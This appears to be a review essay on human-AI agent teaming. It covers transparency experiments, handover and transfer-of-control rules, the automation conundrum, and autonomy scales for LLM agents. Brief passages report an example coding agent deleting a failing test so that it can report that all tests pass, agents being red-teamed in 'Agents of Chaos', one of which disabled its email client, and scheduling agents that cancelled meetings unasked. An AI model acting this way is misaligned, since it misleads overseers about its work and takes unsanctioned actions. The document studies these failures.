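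In the third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant from cold while the operators monitored it and intervened when necessary. Two extra displays showed its current step, its past actions and what it would do next. The operators' awareness, workload and success at the task stayed the same, but they noticed fewer problems in the plant.

The third experiment is the closest of the three to working with an autonomous agent, so it is worrying that transparency didn't help there. The reviewers suggest that the operators could not follow the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The first two experiments also used some separate displays, so the displays are probably not the whole explanation. The third experiment changed both the type of agent and the way it presented its information, so it is impossible to say how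 much each mattered.

### A route planner that showed its reasons

In the drone experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, compliance doubled once people saw the planner's reasons. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) describe the experiment in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*. They recruited 360 students, 120 each from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Each student guided five simulated drones, keeping them apart and out of hazard areas while identifying and attacking targets.

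The students worked in one of four conditions:

- **No aid:** the student had to spot every conflict.
- **Highlighting:** red marks on the map showed where a drone was about to run into trouble, and the student had to reroute it.
- **Planner:** a button lit up when the system had a new route to offer. The student could accept it without seeing it, plot another route or do nothing.
- **Both:** the button lit up and the red marks showed the conflict.

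One alert in ten was false, but the planner's routes always avoided the conflict. A student who accepted every route would have prevented all collisions and made only a few needless detours. No group did this, and Turkish students accepted only 22 percent of the routes when they had the planner alone.

Adding the red marks to the planner more than doubled compliance among American and Turkish students, from an average of 5.47 accepted routes to 13.18. Among Taiwanese students, compliance rose by about 30 percent, from 11.25 to 14.67. They were already willing to accept routes without knowing the reason, so showing it made less difference.

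Chien and colleagues explain the results with three thermostats. An ordinary one shows the temperature, the setting and whether the furnace is on, so its owner can see what it will do. A manual one shows the temperatures, but the owner has to start the furnace. An opaque one shows nothing, so the owner has to trust it. On this account, people rely on trust when they lack information. The correlation between trust and accepted routes was 0.30 when the students had the planner alone, and it fell to a non-significant 0.09 when they could also see the conflicts.

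The "reason" was only a red mark showing the conflict that had triggered the proposal. It didn't show how the planner had chosen the route, which suggests that a useful reason can be short. The marks may also have helped by drawing the students' attention to proposals they would otherwise have missed. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

The students with both aids, who complied more, had the fewest near-collisions, but their drones spent longer in hazard areas than those of students with the planner alone. Students with no aid avoided hazards best, which Chien and colleagues call counterintuitive. Compliance is a good sign only if the agent is usually right, as it was here. If half the alerts had been false, it would have been better for the red marks to lead people to reject more routes.

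The experiment complicates the rule that automated agents need to report only their mode, limits and faults. The planner is automated on a strict reading of Kaber's requirements, since other people set its goal, yet many students wouldn't use it until they saw a reason. A better rule seems to be that an agent should give reasons whenever a person has to judge an action they can't predict or check. Autonomous agents will put people in this position more often, but an automated agent that makes proposals can too.

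### How much a person can take in

An agent that reported every goal, reason and forecast would soon overwhelm the people it works with. Human teams avoid this problem with shared mental models. A mental model is a simplified picture of how something works, and a team shares one if its members use the same picture to interpret events and predict what the others will do. The shared picture may cover the equipment, the task, each member's strengths and who does what.

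Lyons and colleagues stress that teammates can share a model without passing on every piece of information. They cite research in which the best teams conveyed their broad intentions instead of everything they knew. Good teammates also volunteer information, which may be difficult for machines. In one simulation, a program took one of three roles in a drone crew. Crews with the program did as well as crews of human novices but volunteered less information.

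Scali and Macredie apply this idea to agents whose surroundings change. They name three conditions that make it harder for people to follow an agent:

- **Time pressure:** people have less time to hear and understand an explanation.
- **Unpredictability:** an agent may foresee events that look random to a person, so its actions come as a surprise. The model behind the forecast is often hard to explain, especially in real time.
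- **Many entities:** each additional vehicle, patient or target is one more thing to keep in mind. An agent can track thousands, but a person can't.

An agent can cope with more of all three than a person can. People can absorb only so much at a time, so the agent has to compress what it tells them or leave something out. Scali and Macredie suggest that it should switch to a more abstract shared model, as someone might describe Italy to a friend as a boot but use a street map to find a museum.

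In one example, a human pilot drives a vehicle over rough ground, and an artificial navigator directs the pilot to waypoints that the navigator learns about during the mission. At first there are few waypoints, and the navigator gives the exact position of each and the order in which it plans to visit them.

Suppose the pilot needs two seconds to take in each position. With four waypoints, reading the whole list takes eight seconds, so the pilot can easily keep up if a new waypoint arrives every five minutes. With forty waypoints, it takes 80 seconds. If a new one arrives every ten seconds, eight more will have come in by the time the pilot finishes, so the pilot's picture of the mission is always out of date.

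At some point before this happens, the navigator changes what it communicates. It shows how dense the waypoints are in each part of the map and gives an exact position only for the next one. The pilot no longer knows the full route, but can see that most of the remaining waypoints are in the east and that the vehicle is heading there.

Switching between the two kinds of map requires a pilot who has practiced with both and knows them equally well. The navigator should tell the pilot clearly when it switches, and it has to monitor how difficult the situation is, for example by counting waypoints and unexpected events.

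Scali and Macredie present these ideas as two hypotheses: that transparency will break down as the waypoints multiply, and that a more abstract model can restore it. They planned to test both in a virtual environment by making the task more complex and comparing agents that change the model with agents that don't. Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment is consistent with the first hypothesis, since operators who had to follow an agent as well as the plant noticed less about the plant. The experiment doesn't address the second hypothesis.

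Earlier research on agents that adapt to changing conditions focused on adjusting their level of automation, which changes how much the person has to do. Scali and Macredie want the agent to stay fully autonomous and adjust its messages instead. This seems better than giving the pilot more of the decisions, because a pilot who is too busy to read forty positions is also too busy to put them in order. A third option is to slow the task down, for example by stopping the vehicle for two minutes, if that is safe, so that the navigator can explain everything.

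A more serious drawback is that abstraction hides mistakes. If the navigator puts a waypoint on the wrong side of a river, a pilot who sees the exact positions may notice, but one who sees only the densities almost certainly won't. This matters a great deal if the pilot is the fallback, and less if the pilot is a teammate who relies on the navigator to get the route right, so the proposal suits autonomous agents better than automated ones.

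An agent that chooses what to leave out also gains some power over the person. A navigator that started choosing what to report would move up towards level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Midwood proposes a different way to save time. In combat, a recommendation with a short rationale, the system's confidence and its next action may be more useful to a pilot than an exhaustive explanation. The reasons are shorter but still tied to a specific action that the pilot can reject. This proposal also has not been tested.

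An agent can also save some information for later. Alonso and de la Puente describe a proposal for an "ethical black box" that, like a flight recorder, would record how and why a robot acted. Accident investigators need far more detail than a pilot, but they have weeks to read it. The navigator could therefore show densities to the pilot and log every position for investigators.

### AI agents on long tasks

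The question of how much to report changes when an AI agent works for hours, because its user may not be watching at all. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant, built on a language model, that organizes a person's busy week. It can read the person's email and calendar and arrange meetings with other people. The user might be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. The assistant needs to ask before some actions, because otherwise it will eventually do something the user didn't want, but asking before every action would make it hardly worth having.

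One established approach to deciding whether to ask the user a question is to weigh the burden of the interruption against the value of the answer. Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time, and a wrong guess would take an hour to fix. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of guessing wrong, guessing loses six minutes on average, so it should ask. If the chance is 1 percent, guessing loses about half a minute on average, so the agent should go ahead and note its assumption where the user can find it. This calculation requires the agent to know how likely it is to be wrong. Mirsky and colleagues treat that as a problem in itself, since an agent has to recognize when its understanding of a person is too unreliable to act on.

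Reasons are also less dependable when a language model supplies them. The route planner's red marks showed the conflict that had triggered its proposal, but a language model generates a written explanation, and Mirsky and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer. A fluent explanation may then make people more willing to accept a recommendation without telling them what it is based on. The SAT model assumes that the reasons an agent reports at Level 2 are its real ones, so someone has to check whether this is true of agents that use language models.

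Mirsky and colleagues recommend that agents keep track of their responsibilities and outstanding commitments as well as the steps they have completed. They also want agents to base statements of confidence on evidence from the task, and to let users see and challenge the assumptions behind a conclusion. For a coding agent that has worked overnight, this suggests a report covering how it understood the goal, what it changed, what it can't undo, what it assumed and what remains to be done. That list is an inference from their recommendations. The report's length and timing would depend on the user's role, since an approver needs to see the risky items before the agent acts on them and an observer can read them in the morning.

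Mirsky and colleagues point out that selective disclosure can change a person's decisions even if every disclosed fact is true. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test can truthfully report that all the tests pass. A user who reads only that report will probably accept the work, but a user who also gets an automatically generated list of changed files can see that a test is missing. The list is more reliable on this point because the agent doesn't write it.

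## When an agent should hand control back

When a hospital's medicine robot gets stuck in an elevator, a nurse who learns of it may still not know whose job it now is to deliver the antibiotics. The robot's designers have to decide that beforehand. They can fix the moment of handover in advance, let a detected risk trigger it, or have the agent estimate whether a person's answer is worth waiting for. All of these rules assume that the person and the agent take turns, but there are other ways to divide a task.

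### Sharing control and trading it

Sheridan and Verplank drew the basic distinction between sharing and trading control in the same 1978 report as their ten levels. A person and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* it when they work on it at different times. A driver whose car gently turns the steering wheel towards the middle of the lane is sharing control of the steering. The same driver can simultaneously trade control of the speed by using adaptive cruise control, which handles the speed alone until the driver presses a pedal.

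*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses "shared control" in a narrow sense. People often apply the term to any arrangement in which the machine is imperfect and the person matters. In the paper's sense, a system that only warns the driver doesn't qualify, because the driver still decides and steers alone. The computer that stabilizes some military aircraft doesn't qualify either, because the pilot couldn't stabilize them at all. By this test, most AI agents trade control with their users. A programmer and a coding agent take turns working on the code, and sending an email can't be divided between a person and an agent.

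Shared control largely avoids the problem of handover, since the driver never lets go of the wheel. The paper grew out of ten years of classroom debates among its three authors about whether sharing control is better for cars than trading it. One argues that guiding forces on the wheel keep drivers involved, so that they can catch the automation's mistakes. Another replies that trading control is the more promising way to make roads safer. An earlier review found that shared control improved performance only slightly over manual driving, though supporters of shared control say that performance was never the aim. The three agree in the end that trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones. Few experiments have compared the two directly, so this conclusion is still mostly a judgment.

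### Rules fixed by the level of automation

The SAE levels contain the simplest kind of handover rule. When the car can't continue, a level 3 car prompts its user to take over, while a level 4 car must stop safely by itself.

UN Regulation 157, which dates from 2020, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver watching. If the driver doesn't respond to a level 3 car's request to take over, the car must bring itself to a stop, but normally it may not begin to do so until ten seconds after the first request. At 100 kilometers an hour, it covers about 280 meters in that time. Stopping itself as a last resort resembles what a level 4 car does, except that a level 3 car may rely on the driver first.

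Ten seconds looks generous next to measured takeover times. De Winter and colleagues mention that by 2019 Bo Zhang and others had collected 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over. The average was a little under three seconds. But a driver can grab the wheel in three seconds without yet knowing why they need to take over. People in an experiment also have good reason to expect a request soon, unlike a commuter who has made dozens of trips without one.

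Everyone can learn a fixed rule beforehand, but it can't take account of the particular driver. Ten seconds may be plenty for a driver who is looking out of the window and far too little for one who has fallen asleep. The level 4 rule avoids this problem, but only where stopping is safe. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun.

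### The automation conundrum

The level 3 rule relies on a driver who isn't driving to take over. Endsley's automation conundrum is that the more automation the car has, and the more reliable it is, the less able this driver is to do so. The National Academies glossary quotes her explanation that "more" covers additional functions, longer periods and longer sequences of tasks, as well as higher levels. A coding agent that works for eight hours instead of eight minutes therefore makes the problem worse, even at the same level of autonomy.

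In slides for a talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), Endsley lists several causes. People who trust a system monitor it less, sometimes on purpose. The automation may also change the feedback they get. People who do keep watching take in information passively, so they are slower to understand a problem than if they had been doing the task.

The slides also show how much reliability can vary. In California in 2017, Mercedes-Benz's test cars averaged 4.5 miles between disengagements of the automation, and Waymo's averaged 5,596. At 30 miles an hour, that is one disengagement every nine minutes for Mercedes-Benz and one every 187 hours for Waymo. A Mercedes-Benz test driver would have had little time to lose concentration, whereas someone who commuted for an hour a day in the Waymo car would have had to be ready for a disengagement that came about once every six months. Endsley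 thought that even these cars needed an alert driver, because human drivers crash only about once every 491,641 miles. The comparison is rough, since many disengagements presumably wouldn't have ended in a crash.

Given the conundrum, the riskiest machines may be the moderately reliable ones, which fail too rarely to keep people alert but too often to do without them. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its supervisor misses 5 percent of the failures, which causes five accidents. An engineer then halves the failures to 50, but the supervisor, who now has less practice and less reason to watch, misses 12 percent of them, which causes six. If the engineer had cut the failures to one a year, there could be at most one accident, however inattentive the supervisor became.

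The strength of the effect is uncertain. De Winter and colleagues point out that automated driving can improve awareness when drivers have a reason to stay attentive. They also find little experimental evidence that people lose skills through using automation, partly because a proper study would have to keep some people away from it for a long time. They describe a 1958 experiment in which people who had learned to hold a model plane steady returned after one to two years and did worse in their first 15 minutes than at the end of their training. Other research suggests that people retain continuous skills like this fairly well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. After a year of automated driving, someone might still steer well but be slow to remember how to switch the system off.

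### Rules triggered by risk

An agent can also work alone until it detects a particular danger, much as an agent at Feng and colleagues' approver level asks the user only when it is stuck or an action is risky. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested such a rule on 450 people in the United States. The participants supplied real personal information, including things they didn't want the others in a conversation to know. An agent using the language model GPT-4o-mini then spoke for them in a group chat, either a weekly meeting with colleagues or a discussion of a family trip. The colleagues and relatives were also programs, with largely scripted lines.

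The experiment had nine conditions with 50 people in each. The agent could use all of the participant's information, only the part that the participant was willing to share, or none. It also had one of three degrees of autonomy:

- **No autonomy:** the agent sent nothing until the participant had approved or edited the message.
- **Risk-triggered:** the agent sent messages by itself, but if a second model detected sensitive content, it held the message back for approval.
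- **Full autonomy:** the agent sent everything, and the participant could only watch.

Participants worried most about privacy, and trusted the agent least, when it could use everything they had told it. The risk-triggered rule weakened both effects. People with the risk-triggered agent also reported less concern and more trust than people who approved every message. Surprisingly, they felt more in control, although they had less control. Concern and trust did not differ significantly between full autonomy and no autonomy.

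Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests for approval tire people and push responsibility onto them. Another possible reason is that an interruption just before a leak shows people that the safeguard works, while someone who approves every action never sees the agent hold back.

They also report that the rule helped people notice leaks, but the evidence is weak. Of the people with the risk-triggered agent, 68 percent correctly identified a leak, compared with 62 percent of those who approved every message and 58 percent of those who only watched. The percentages fit groups of 50, made up of the people whose agents could use everything, so 34 people noticed a leak with the risk-triggered agent and 31 did when they approved every message. A difference of three people could easily be chance.

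More worryingly, 56 of those 150 people did not notice that the agent had revealed something they had marked as sensitive. Asking people to approve a message protects them only if they can tell what is wrong with it.

The rule also depends on how accurate its detector is. Among 2,250 messages, the detector flagged 3 harmless ones and missed 61 that contained sensitive information, or about one in six of the leaks. People who had experienced a missed warning reported lower trust. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer leaks but interrupt people more often. Zhang and colleagues later tried DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller open-source model, which caught about 96 percent of the leaks, but about one in ten of its alarms was false.

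### Rules based on expected value

The risk-triggered agent holds its message until the participant answers. That does little harm in a simulated chat, but a delay in real use may keep other people waiting. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe this problem in Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that served their research group at the University of Southern California for over six months in the early 2000s. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give a talk. It reached its user through handheld computers and phones, often without reliable information about where the user was.

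At first, Friday learned from examples which decisions to leave to its user. It then waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people at a meeting sat without knowing whether the user would come. The researchers changed Friday to decide for itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes. Once, when the time ran out, a Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours.

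Scerri and colleagues concluded that treating handover as one choice between asking and acting was a mistake. They replaced that choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps. H means giving control to the human, A means letting the agent decide, and D means changing the arrangements to gain time, for example by postponing a meeting. Under H(5)A, the agent asks the human and decides alone if no answer comes within five minutes. Under ADH, the agent tries to decide, postpones the meeting if it can't, and then asks the human.

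To compare strategies, they estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely each party is to respond by a given time, what a delay costs everyone, and what it costs to change the arrangements. If an agent asks a person and takes the decision back at time T, the expected value is:

EV(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. The first term covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide alone.

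The best T is the point where this value stops rising. Waiting another minute improves the decision only if the reply arrives in that minute, but the delay does some harm either way. The agent should therefore keep waiting as long as the chance of a reply in the next minute, times how much the reply would improve the decision, is greater than the harm from another minute's delay.

The following case is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The human's decisions have a quality of 0.95 and the agent's 0.70, so a reply is worth an extra 0.25. Replies arrive at a constant rate of r per minute. Waiting t minutes costs 0.0005t², so the marginal cost, which is the cost per extra minute at time t, is 0.001t. The agent should wait while:

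r × 0.25 > 0.001t

If replies take 10 minutes on average, r is 0.1, and the two sides are equal at 25 minutes. If replies take 30 minutes on average, r is about 0.033, and the agent should take the decision back after about 8 minutes. The agent should wait longer for the person who answers faster because each minute of waiting is more likely to bring an answer.

The expected values show how much the choice of strategy matters:

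| Strategy | Replies take 10 minutes on average | Replies take 30 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask, and decide alone after 5 minutes | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Ask, and decide alone at the best time | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Waiting indefinitely is nearly the best strategy with the faster person and by far the worst with the slower one. The five-minute limit is about right for the slower person but gives up on the faster one too early. A designer can't tell which of these simple rules is safe without an estimate of how quickly someone replies.

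Postponing the meeting can help too. If the faster person hasn't answered after 25 minutes, the agent could move the meeting back by 15 minutes. Another minute of delay would then do only as much harm as it did at minute 10, so the agent could wait another 15 minutes. This is worthwhile if the penalty for moving the meeting is less than about 0.07.

The illustration assumes that a reply is equally likely in every minute. In practice, someone who hasn't answered for 20 minutes may be asleep or on a plane, so the agent should probably give up sooner.

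It also assumes that the person will decide well, which the automation conundrum gives reason to doubt. Someone who has hardly followed the agent's work might decide with a quality of only 0.75. The agent should then wait only 5 minutes for the faster person and less than 2 for the slower one. If the person's quality fell below 0.70, the agent shouldn't ask at all. An agent that followed this rule would stop consulting people about tasks they were out of practice at, which would leave them with even less practice.

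Users of Electric Elves sometimes wanted to overrule the calculation, for example to keep certain decisions for themselves. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users forbid or require an action. A company could use the same kind of rule to reserve some decisions for people, accepting slightly worse results now so that its staff can still take over later.

### Handover in current AI agents

Designers of AI agents still use both the one-shot request and the version with a time limit. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that escalates a decision stops until someone responds, which is H with no time limit. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a support agent whose customer has two orders but mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a colleague which order the customer means and uses a default answer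 if nobody replies in time, which is H(t)A. This works as long as the default does little harm. Leaving both orders alone would be a sensible default, but cancelling both would repeat the mistake of the Friday agent that cancelled the weekly meeting.

Mirsky and colleagues also recommend transfer-of-control strategies for current agents. They add that the agent's model must include whether the agent can reverse an action, what permissions it has and whether anyone is available. Asking a person achieves nothing if they lack the context, time or expertise to answer. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), people may also approve whatever the agent confidently recommends. It suggests asking people only where their judgment could change the decision, and using code for the checks that code does better.

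A person's availability becomes harder to predict when they oversee many agents, because each question delays the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation. An agent that lacks information can search for it, ask for it, or do both and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Once the agent has finished everything else it can do, the best policy uses two thresholds for the number of failed searches to determine whether it should search again or ask.

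An agent can hand control to a stronger model instead of a person. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent does this when the expected cost of continuing exceeds that of handing over. This avoids interrupting anyone, but it doesn't help if only the user has the missing information.

### Whether handing back makes an agent more autonomous

Except for a simple time limit, these rules work only if something detects that the agent needs help. An agent may miss even simple mistakes. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file in the wrong place, although its earlier search had shown where the file was. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing from code that included that step. A supervisor who sees the first mistake has to decide whether to take over, check the agent's later claims more carefully or let it continue.

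Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, treats the ability to recognize such limits as a step up in autonomy. The scale has six levels:

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | A factory arm that repeats its motions even if the part is missing |
| 1 | Support | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
| 2 | Occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum that cleans by itself but needs help with new obstacles |
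| 3 | Limited autonomy | A surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| 4 | Full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot that works continuously but that supervisors can override |
| 5 | Full autonomy | A program that runs a farm and revises its own long-term strategy |

The vacuum and the surgical robot both need people, but the surgical robot decides when to hand control back, so it ranks one level of autonomy higher. Kaber treats needing a human fallback as a mark of automation, so both robots are automated in his view.

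Kaber's requirement of independence and Mirsky's scale measure different things. Suppose two surgical robots can each handle 95 operations out of 100. The first calls the surgeon for the remaining five, while the second continues without help. Both need help equally often, so Kaber's requirement doesn't distinguish them, and the second might even look more independent because it never asks. Mirsky's scale ranks the first higher, and a hospital would probably prefer it too.

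Kaber and Mirsky agree at the top of the scale. If engineers improved the first robot until it could handle all 100 operations, it would become more independent in Kaber's sense and could also rise above Mirsky's level 3. Before that point, a robot that learns to call the surgeon rises on Mirsky's scale but stays where it was in Kaber's framework. Feng and colleagues are closer to Kaber, since an agent at their highest level overcomes obstacles by itself and has no way to involve the user.

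Mirsky also wants agents to be able to take control from people. At level 3, the surgical robot might pause a human surgeon's stitching when it detects bleeding. To do this safely, the robot must judge the surgeon's limits as well as its own. Mirsky therefore proposes starting with settings where the agent and its teammates share aims, and leaving human designers in ultimate control.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and many co-authors, including Mirsky, apply the scale to real agents. They set up six agents that ran around the clock on the language models Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and few restrictions on what they could do to their own virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

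Shapira and colleagues place the agents they studied at level 2. The agents could send email, run commands and manage files, but they couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them. One agent was trying to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the information was gone. A level 3 agent would have told its owner that it couldn't delete the email.

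Yet the same agents tended to request detailed instructions even when their owners wanted them to act alone, and they passed some suspicious emails on to their owners. Frequent requests for help therefore do not show that an agent can recognize when it needs help.

The agents clearly count as automated under Kaber's requirements. People had to install missing software and restart scheduled tasks that had failed to run, and they gave the agents most of their high-level direction. Some of these problems came from bugs in the software around the models, so better software might have made the agents more independent without any change to the models.

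The agents rank low in both frameworks, but the frameworks imply different fixes. Training the email agent to consult its owner before it disables anything would move it towards level 3 while leaving it just as automated in Kaber's sense. Giving it a tool for deleting emails would make it more independent, but no better at recognizing the next task it can't do.

The study looked for failures, so it doesn't show how often agents misjudge their limits in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of ordinary interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex goals, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1 percent, according to figures the software company Cosmic took from Anthropic's study. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*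 lists the most common reasons for stopping. The agent offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, asked for diagnostic information in 21 percent, and asked about a vague request in 13 percent.

The study also found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent, according to the summary that CFA UK reproduces. But experienced users also interrupt more often. This is mildly encouraging, because given the conundrum, one might expect people who stop approving each step to stop watching too. However, they may interrupt more because they give the agent harder work, and interrupting to supply a missing fact is much easier than taking over a failing task.

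Claude Code stopped to ask in 16.4 percent of turns, which seems closer to Mirsky's level 3 than anything the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did reliably, though Kaber would count it against Claude Code's independence. But an agent that offers a choice between approaches may only be asking for the user's preference, without having reached a limit. The figure also doesn't show how many of the questions were necessary, or how often Claude Code went ahead when it should have asked. Zhang and colleagues could measure both kinds of error in their leak detector because people had checked all 2,250 messages. A similar check on a sample of coding sessions would show whether the agent stops at the right times.
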